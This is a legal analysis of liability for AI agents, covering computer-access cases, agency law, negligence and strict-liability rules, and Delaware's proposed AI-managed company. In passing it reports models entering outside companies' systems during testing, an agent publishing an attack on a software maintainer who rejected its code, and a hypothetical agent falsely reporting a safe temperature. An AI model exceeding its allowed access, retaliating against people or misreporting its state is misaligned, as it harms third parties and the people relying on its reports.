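*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was the most favorable precedent for Amazon. Power ran a website that let people see several social networks in one place. Facebook users gave Power their passwords, and Power used their accounts to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had violated the CFAA. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*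 (2026), the rule allows a platform to revoke a third party's access even when users have agreed to it.

From Amazon's side, the two cases look much alike. In both, customers were willing, the website objected, and the company carried on after the website tried to block it. The court in *Amazon* distinguished the earlier case because the judges there had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's servers and focused on whether it was authorized. According to Cooley, Power's own systems had also sent the messages. Power was also running its own promotion, whereas a Comet user gets the charger she asked for. Both differences are real, but the second seems more relevant to who acted.

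In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a lower court had already held that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers when it collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, because it clicks and buys, but the Ninth Circuit still treated the lack of direct contact as decisive.

A developer's liability under the CFAA may therefore depend on where the agent's browser runs. Suppose two agents buy the same charger for the same customer. One uses a browser on the customer's laptop, and the other uses a browser on the developer's servers. Amazon receives identical orders, but only the second developer has contacted Amazon's computers itself. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid such direct connections. This is good legal advice, but where the browser runs has little to do with whether the agent is safe or whether the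 customer wanted the purchase.

*Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) raises the same problem for software that customers operate. RMG supplied ticket brokers with a program that bought scarce concert tickets faster than any fan could. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software while RMG gave continuing help, such as routing their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Under the reasoning in *Amazon*, the brokers bought the tickets, so one might expect Ticketmaster to have had no case against RMG.

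Ticketmaster nevertheless won a preliminary injunction against RMG, based on copyright, a ban on circumventing technical protection, and breach of its terms of use. It did not get one under the CFAA because it had not quantified its losses. The two cases are therefore compatible, and *RMG* indicates what Amazon might try next. Goldman suggests a line between supplying a tool and helping so much that the supplier becomes the actor, but nobody yet knows where that line is. He compares the problem to Cablevision's recording service, where the volitional conduct test made the customer the copier because the customer pressed the button. An AI agent's user also starts the process, but the agent then carries out the remaining steps itself.

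### When the software company is the agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control, so the Assistant is an agent only in the everyday sense. *Delegating to Machines* notes that the American Law Institute's summary of agency law requires an agent to be a person with legal capacity. A program does not qualify, but the company that supplies it can, as *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) shows.

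Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and he was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it was not Mobley's employer and had only supplied software. But the federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include the employer's agents. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the claims because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose software recommended some candidates and rejected others. She contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants in a spreadsheet. That employer sets the criteria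 and makes the decision, so the spreadsheet's maker does not become its agent.

In this reasoning, the agent is the company, Workday, which uses the software to do its job as a recruiter uses a telephone. A program cannot be sued, so if the judge had called the program the agent, Mobley would have had claims only against more than 100 employers, each of which might have known little about how the screening worked.

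The decision came at the pleading stage and interpreted statutes that expressly mention agents, so it does not make software vendors agents in general. In 2025 Judge Lin let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice excludes a protected group more often than others. Mobley therefore does not have to show that anyone intended the exclusion, which is one of the hardest things to show when a machine is involved.

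Judge Lin's comparison with a spreadsheet suggests that a court would do better to ask how much of the decision the customer delegated than where the server is located. A Comet user who names a particular charger has decided nearly everything herself. If she instead asks for "a good birthday present for my brother, under $100", Perplexity's system chooses the product, and the company looks more like a personal shopper. That would not free the user from responsibility, because principals are generally responsible for what their agents do within their authority. But Perplexity could be liable too, because under ordinary agency law people who commit a wrong are liable for it even when acting for someone else.

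### When no user chose the act

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' computer systems during testing. No customer had asked for this, so the Ninth Circuit's answer in *Amazon*, that the user did it, does not apply.

The companies' own role is easier to establish than Perplexity's was. A developer that tests its own model gives the instructions and normally runs the test on computers it controls, with no shopper or shopper's browser in between. ZwillGen's lawyers think that an agent's autonomy and the developer's control over the agent's actions on an outside site may be critical in later cases. Ropes & Gray expect the analysis to change as agents act with less direction from users. On either view, a developer would struggle to argue that someone else had gained access.

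Intent is a much bigger obstacle. The CFAA requires intentional access, and a model that is only a tool has no intent the law recognizes. EFF observes that the Ninth Circuit could avoid questions about AI intent for that reason, but the user in *Amazon* at least meant to visit the store. In a test that goes wrong, the court would have to look for intent among the engineers. If they meant the model to stay inside the test, they did not intend it to enter a stranger's network, even if they intended everything they typed. A prosecutor would have a better case if the engineers saw from their records that the model had reached a real company but still let it continue.

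A court could borrow from *Quoine* and examine what the engineers knew from the time they designed the test until they stopped it. Knowing generally that models sometimes exceed their instructions would probably not be enough, just as general knowledge was not enough in *Walters*. The CFAA also supports this conclusion, because it bars civil suits under the statute for negligent software design.

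Negligence is therefore the more natural claim. The company whose systems a model entered would have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, such as cutting the test off from the internet or having someone monitor it and stop it if necessary. That should be easier than finding the flaw that makes a chatbot invent a crime, since isolating a test does not leave anyone with fewer useful answers. Foreseeability should not be difficult to prove either. A developer tests a model because it does not yet know what the model will do, and since July 2026 no developer can say that an intrusion of this kind was unimaginable.

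The claimant may still recover little. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases between strangers, and the main loss from an intrusion may be the cost of investigating it. A court would be more willing to award damages if the model had damaged equipment or, perhaps, destroyed data. The developer could argue that the claimant had protected its systems poorly, which in most states would reduce the award rather than defeat the claim.

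Trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's movable property, might not cover a model that accessed a computer system without damaging or disrupting it. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court required damage to the system or interference with its working. But a developer has little to gain from arguing that the model acted on its own. California's AB 316 bars that defense, and even without the law, the developer would still face the question of why nobody had stopped the model.

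### When nobody knows whose agent it was

OpenAI and Anthropic came forward themselves. In February 2026, however, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, could not identify the owner of an agent that had submitted a change to the software's code under the name MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project wanted contributions from people. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and attributed the rejection to prejudice and insecurity.

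Someone later contacted him anonymously, claimed to be the operator, and said they had not told the agent to write the attack. That person would be the deployer, even if they were a hobbyist rather than a business. If the account is true, no human chose the target or the words, and the operator found out only after the agent had published them.

Much of the post was opinion, which American law protects, so Shambaugh might have had only a weak defamation claim against anyone. If an agent instead falsely accused a maintainer of stealing donations, she could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the website hosting the post to reveal who opened the account. American courts usually require some evidence for the claim before they order an anonymous speaker to be identified. That protection makes sense for a whistleblower but is harder to justify for someone who left a program running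 and never read what it published.

Even a successful order may produce only a disposable email address. HaystackID warns that records of an agent's actions can be split between the user's device, the user's account and an outside AI provider. If the deployer ran the model on a home computer, there may be no provider records. Section 230 probably protects the website, because somebody else supplied the post. The people who wrote the agent software may have given it away and had no contact with the deployer. The maintainer would then have nobody to sue, even with a good claim.

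*Delegating to Machines* recommends identifiers that make an agent's part in an activity visible. The kind Amazon wanted from Perplexity would let a website recognize and block the software, but it wouldn't show who deployed the agent, because thousands of people may run the same software. To find the deployer, the maintainer needs an identifier traceable to a person or company, and a deployer who wants to avoid responsibility has good reason not to use one.

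## Liability rules for AI agents compared

Suppose a small company uses an AI agent, rented from a developer, to manage the cold rooms of a shared warehouse. Each year the agent has a 1% chance of switching off the wrong room overnight and ruining $500,000 worth of a stranger's vaccines. The company could install a separate control that restarts the cooling whenever a room gets too warm. The control would cost $2,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a loss to 0.4%.

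If the vaccines spoil, no person will have chosen the command that spoiled them. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several rules for who should pay. The rules differ in what the owner has to prove and whether they give anyone a reason to install the control.

### Negligence

Under ordinary negligence law, the vaccine owner must show that the management company or the developer failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. The missing control is good evidence against the company. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and this one costs $2,000 a year and prevents an average of $3,000 in losses. If the company had installed the control and the vaccines had spoiled anyway, the owner would bear the loss unless the developer had been careless.

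In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that tort law needs refinements rather than an overhaul. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan also favors negligence but wants courts to widen it, so that developers would owe a duty of care even for economic or emotional injury if their model's behavior closely resembled serious human wrongdoing. This would help victims who have lost only money, whose claims American courts often reject.

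Ramakrishnan would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. Under that doctrine, a court can infer a defect from the way a product failed, as when a new car's brakes stop working on the first drive. The vaccine owner could then rely on the shutdown as evidence of carelessness. This would help because outsiders have little information about how companies design and test AI agents, as Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents*. But the inference is weaker for a language model than for brakes, because new brakes rarely fail unless somebody made a mistake, while even a carefully tested model sometimes makes errors. A court that inferred carelessness from every error would in effect be imposing strict liability.

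### Treating the agent like an employee

Vicarious liability would make the management company pay for its agent's wrongful acts, as an employer pays for those of its staff, even if it had chosen and supervised the agent carefully. The vaccine owner would have to prove that the agent acted wrongfully in the course of its work. The rule's advantage is that a business could not escape liability by replacing its night watchman with software.

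The obstacle is that the employee must have committed a tort. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an AI agent's behavior can be a tort only if the agent had a legal duty to violate. It presents this as a reason to give AI agents real duties, instead of having courts pretend that an agent is a person and overlook the differences. A legislature could also avoid the problem with a simpler rule, making a business liable for an agent's action whenever it would be liable for the same action by an employee.

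Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses the law of agency as a guide to AI agents without claiming that it applies to them directly. Agency law is most useful for assessing the choices that people make. A principal is liable for carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent, and a similar rule could cover the businesses that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Human agents must also tell their principals important facts, and they generally need consent to appoint subagents, except in an emergency. Both rules would be sensible for an AI agent that can start other agents, although it is hard to establish what a model "knows" and therefore what it should have disclosed.

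Agency law is much less useful where it depends on motives or supervision. An employer can offer a worker a bonus or threaten dismissal, but money doesn't influence an AI agent unless someone has trained the agent to seek it. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. Supervision is difficult because agents can work faster than people can follow, and a company that checked every command would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

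The most serious difficulty concerns control. Employers are generally liable for their employees but not for independent contractors, and courts distinguish the two largely by how much control the employer has. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that under this rule "operators of AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control" them. The management company, for example, would be safer from liability if it did not monitor its agent.

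A duty of care that rises with an agent's expertise could also backfire. An agent built for refrigeration would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same job. Kolt worries that large developers would then avoid building specialized agents and leave that work to smaller companies that build less safe agents.

Kolt would instead allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. These are the right considerations, but they can point to different defendants. The management company may be able to prevent the loss easily but have almost no money, while the developer has plenty of money but has never seen the warehouse.

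### Strict liability for the deployer or the developer

If the deployer were strictly liable, the vaccine owner would only have to prove that the agent's shutdown ruined the vaccines. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, takes roughly this approach. It would make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for the harm the system causes, even when someone misuses it.

The best argument for strict liability is that the deployer decides whether to use an agent at all. Suppose the agent saves the management company $3,000 a year in wages, but the control costs $2,000 and the agent still causes other people an average of $2,000 in losses. Using the agent then costs $1,000 more in total than it saves. Under negligence, a careful company would not have to pay for other people's losses, so it would keep the agent and come out $1,000 ahead. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for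 them, so it would go back to employing a person.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all these risks. Its example is a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. The objection is fair when the user could not have prevented the attack. Still, someone has to bear the loss, and the vaccine owner had even less to do with the agent than the user did.

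Making the developer strictly liable would put the cost on the company that knows most about the model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for defective software, but it would not help a business that lost its stock of vaccines. In the United States, Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, the legal category for an item that the factory made wrongly. A victim would then have to prove that the data was inadequate, but not that the developer could have chosen a safer design. The category fits awkwardly, as Herbosch partly concedes, because every copy of the model comes from the same data, which makes a poor choice of data look more like a poor design.

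The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that the law should go further and treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then be liable for harm even if the AI had no defect. This is easier to defend for a model that could help someone build a weapon than for one that controls a refrigerator. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

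*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares lawsuits with two alternatives. One gives companies immunity if they accept safeguards such as outside audits and public disclosures. The vaccine owner would lose a claim in exchange for audits that might have prevented the loss, which is worthwhile only if audits prevent losses better than the threat of damages does. The other is a no-fault compensation scheme, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. If every company paid the same fee, none would save money by installing the control, so the fee would have to depend on how safely each company used its agents.

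### Ignoring the machine's intentions

Some claims require a particular state of mind. Suppose the agent also emails the vaccine owner that the room is at the right temperature, although its sensor shows otherwise. If an employee had knowingly written that, the owner could sue for fraud. But an AI agent has no intentions in the human sense, and the manager knew nothing about the message.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that rules based on intention might immunize the use of AI from liability. They propose objective standards, which many areas of law already contain. A court would consider what a reasonable person with the same information as the AI would have known, rather than whether the software had intent. The people and companies behind the agent would be liable. Kolt quotes the underlying principle that nobody should get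 "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent" for a human one.

Gervais and Nay (2026) offer a more flexible version in *The Phantom Agent*. They propose a list of factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. Courts could then treat fraud differently from copyright, but businesses would find the results harder to predict.

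An objective standard would have simplified *Quoine*, where the judges had to work out what a programmer had been thinking long before the disputed trades. Such a standard is harder to justify where the law requires a guilty mind in order to protect defendants, as the actual malice rule does. If a reasonable person's knowledge were enough for liability whenever a machine wrote the words, a politician could sue over an AI summary much more easily than over a newspaper article containing the same mistake. Criminal punishment raises a similar concern, since a manager should not go to prison for something that only the software could have detected.

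### California's AB 316 and the personhood bans

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, is a narrower rule. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In California, the management company therefore could not argue that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that the control would not have saved the vaccines, that nobody could have foreseen the shutdown, or that someone else was partly at fault.

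AB 316 does not create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) makes the general point that rejecting autonomy as an excuse does not make one party responsible for everything, and that tort law already has ways to divide liability among several parties. The statute saves victims the cost of litigating the excuse, but its practical effect may be modest because courts had already shown little sympathy for it, including when Air Canada raised it.

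Laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah deny legal personhood to AI, so an AI agent cannot be a defendant and nobody can shift a debt onto it. These laws leave the question of who pays for an agent's mistakes to the ordinary rules. Idaho's law was not mainly meant to settle that question, since it also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. The laws also do not clearly stop a company, which is already a legal person, from letting an AI agent run its business.

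The United Kingdom and Singapore have relied on existing law so far. The UK Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper identified the problem but did not recommend a liability rule. The commission's separate review of product liability covers AI. Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises businesses to limit what their agents can do and to keep people accountable for them, but it does not give victims a new legal claim.

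### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, is considering a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage. In July 2025 the governor signed a resolution telling the state's AI Commission to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test of AI agents (BillSponsor, *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*, 2025). The resulting bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), was still a draft on November 19, 2026 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to consider it in 2027.

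An artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would have a single owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. The company would be a legal person that could own property, make contracts and be sued. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes this arrangement as a form of legal personhood, though the AI agent would not itself be a legal person and would own nothing.

**Admission.** Only a business organized in Delaware could apply, so no individual could own an AIC during the test, although the draft generally allows individuals to own one. The applicant would have to describe the risks, prove that it could shut the agent down, and list any state laws from which it wanted an exemption. A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's supreme court, would normally decide within 30 days. The agency that enforces a law could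 veto an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection laws would continue to apply, and nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit or reject an applicant.

**Capital.** The AIC would need enough money for its type of business and for paying its debts on time. Its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, held in cash or something close to cash. The draft leaves that amount for Delaware's Secretary of State to set. Insurance would be optional.

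**Records.** The agent would have to document every action in a signed record, which the owner would have to keep for at least two years after the test. State officials could inspect the records, but the public could not obtain the officials' copies. A victim would have to seek the records through a lawsuit.

**Disclosure.** Before dealing with another business, the AIC would have to disclose who owns it, that a liability shield applies, that the state does not endorse it, when the test ends and how to complain. A business that went ahead would agree to bring any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which does not use juries. The AIC could test its service only with companies and other organizations. The disclosures help people who can decide whether to deal with the AIC, but the vaccine owner would not receive them because it has no dealings with the AIC.

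The owner would not be liable for the AIC's debts merely because it owned the AIC or because the agent had acted on its behalf, as long as the AIC had adequate capital at the time. The owner would lose this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or willful lawbreaking, which includes breaking a law it should have known about, or if it let the AIC do business that it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Other laws could still make the owner liable for its own conduct, such as carelessly putting an untested agent in charge of refrigeration. A separate developer would get no protection.

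The draft also includes a strong objective standard, under which a court would presume that the agent and the AIC knew any fact the agent possessed or could derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. This would make fraud much easier to prove against an AIC than against the management company. The presumption of knowledge may go too far, since a model trained on much of the internet could in principle derive an enormous number of facts. Proving fraud would also be of limited use if the AIC had too little money to pay.

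**Expiry.** Each test would have to finish within 24 months, the sandbox would close after 30, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. An AIC that closed down could give known claimants as little as 120 days to submit their claims.

The draft's capital rules appear to conflict with its liability shield. The owner must add money whenever the AIC needs it to remain adequately capitalized, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose the warehouse agent managed an AIC with $50,000, and the vaccine owner won a $500,000 judgment against the AIC. Read literally, the draft would let the vaccine owner make the AIC's owner cover the shortfall, which would defeat the shield when the AIC could not pay its debts. A court might instead rely on the general rule that the AIC's debts belong only to the AIC. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Delaware Contemplates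 an "Artificial Intelligence Company"* that the law professor Ann Lipton also doubts whether the AIC would provide the intended protection.

### The case for Delaware's plan and the case against it

John Nay, who heads the AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that businesses will use autonomous agents whether or not the law is ready. They say that a recognized legal form would give victims a defined party to sue, and that without one the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A known defendant would have helped anyone trying to find the owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, but an operator who wants to stay anonymous will not apply to a state committee. The plan would therefore mainly cover businesses that victims could already identify.

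Those businesses need another reason to take part. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is their incentive. The state has an incentive too, because company taxes and fees supply about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has described a new type of company as a "huge benefit" to that revenue.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that one of the plan's authors would run the program and the other founded the company building it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez themselves say Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. These ties do not show that Norm Ai wrote the bill, since Zeberkiewicz is a corporate lawyer at another firm and anyone can read the draft. The conflict of interest will matter more once testing begins, because the public will learn how the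 tests went largely from the committee's own reports.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the law professor Andrew Baker objects to the shield itself, which he considers too generous and poorly justified. In October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation.

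The plan's defenders can fairly answer part of this criticism by noting that an AIC would face stricter financial rules than an ordinary limited liability company, which anyone can already form in Delaware with no minimum capital and let an AI agent do its work. Unlike an AIC, however, an ordinary company is run by people whom a victim can sue for their own carelessness and a prosecutor can question. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan makes the broader point that corporations, temples and other nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders for two thousand years. Rajagopalan concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents and that enforcement matters more.

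Gervais and Nay similarly argue that attributing an agent's conduct to people and companies achieves the same practical results as giving the agent legal personhood. This is compatible with Nay's support for the AIC, which attributes the agent's conduct to a company, but it weakens the argument that a new kind of company is needed.

Ohio's House Bill 469 takes the opposite approach to Delaware's. It would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. A person would formally remain in charge, but could still approve everything the agent proposed without reading it.

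### Whether anyone pays for the $2,000 control

The warehouse example shows why capital matters. The control reduces the expected annual loss from $5,000 (1% of $500,000) to $2,000 (0.4% of $500,000). Because it saves $3,000 and costs $2,000, a strictly liable company that could pay the full loss would install it.

If the company has only $50,000 and its owner is not liable for the rest, the most it can lose is $50,000. Spending $2,000 on the control would then reduce its expected payment by only $300, from $500 to $200. Without the control, the vaccine owner would still face a 1% risk and would recover at most a tenth of the loss. Under strict liability, the control saves the company money only if it has more than about $333,000 to lose, because 0.6% of that sum is $2,000.

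Negligence does somewhat better here. A company that installs the control owes nothing if the vaccines spoil anyway, so the control removes its whole expected liability instead of part of it. That liability is still only $500 a year for a company with $50,000 of capital, but the control becomes worthwhile above $200,000. A company with $250,000 would install it under negligence but not under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts being able to tell whether a company was careful, which is easier with a missing temperature control than with a model's training.

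A legislature could therefore require businesses that use risky agents to hold a minimum amount of capital. For this risk, Delaware's Secretary of State would have to set the minimum above $333,000 if limited liability protected the owner. If creditors could make the owner add money, the owner's wealth would matter instead of the business's capital. A high minimum would keep many small businesses, including careful ones, from using these agents, and no single figure suits both an agent used in a warehouse and one that books restaurant tables.

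Compulsory insurance is usually a cheaper solution. An insurer that covered the full $500,000 would charge about $5,000 a year without the control and $2,000 with it, ignoring overheads. The company would then save $3,000 a year in premiums by installing the control, even if it had little money of its own. But the insurer has to check that the control is installed, since a flat premium would remove the incentive. Britain already uses insurance in this way for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 act, the car's insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. For other AI agents, a duty to insure could amount to a ban if insurers continue to exclude AI losses.

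The best rule also depends on who can prevent the loss. Suppose only the developer can prevent it, by making the agent check the contents of a room before switching it off, again for $2,000 a year. A strictly liable management company would pay the developer up to $3,000 for this feature, but a small customer usually has to accept the developer's standard product and terms. If those terms cap the developer's liability at $6,000 in annual fees, the feature saves the developer only $36 a year. If the vaccine owner can claim the full loss from the developer, the feature saves the developer $3,000, so the developer has a reason to add it.

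Scale can also favor liability for the developer. If 1,000 warehouses rent the same agent, installing a control in each would cost $2 million a year. If the developer could reduce the risk as much for all of them with $400,000 of engineering, making each warehouse buy its own control would be wasteful.

Dividing the loss equally between the two companies can give the one able to prevent it too little reason to do so. If only the management company can install the control and it pays half of any loss, the control saves it $1,500 a year, which is less than the control costs. A court would do better to put the whole loss on the company that skipped a worthwhile precaution.

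The vaccine owner may also be able to reduce the risk. If a $100 alarm inside the crate would work as well as the $2,000 control, the owner should buy the alarm. An owner who was always compensated in full would have little reason to buy it, which is why courts can usually reduce the damages of someone who ignored an obvious precaution, even under strict liability.
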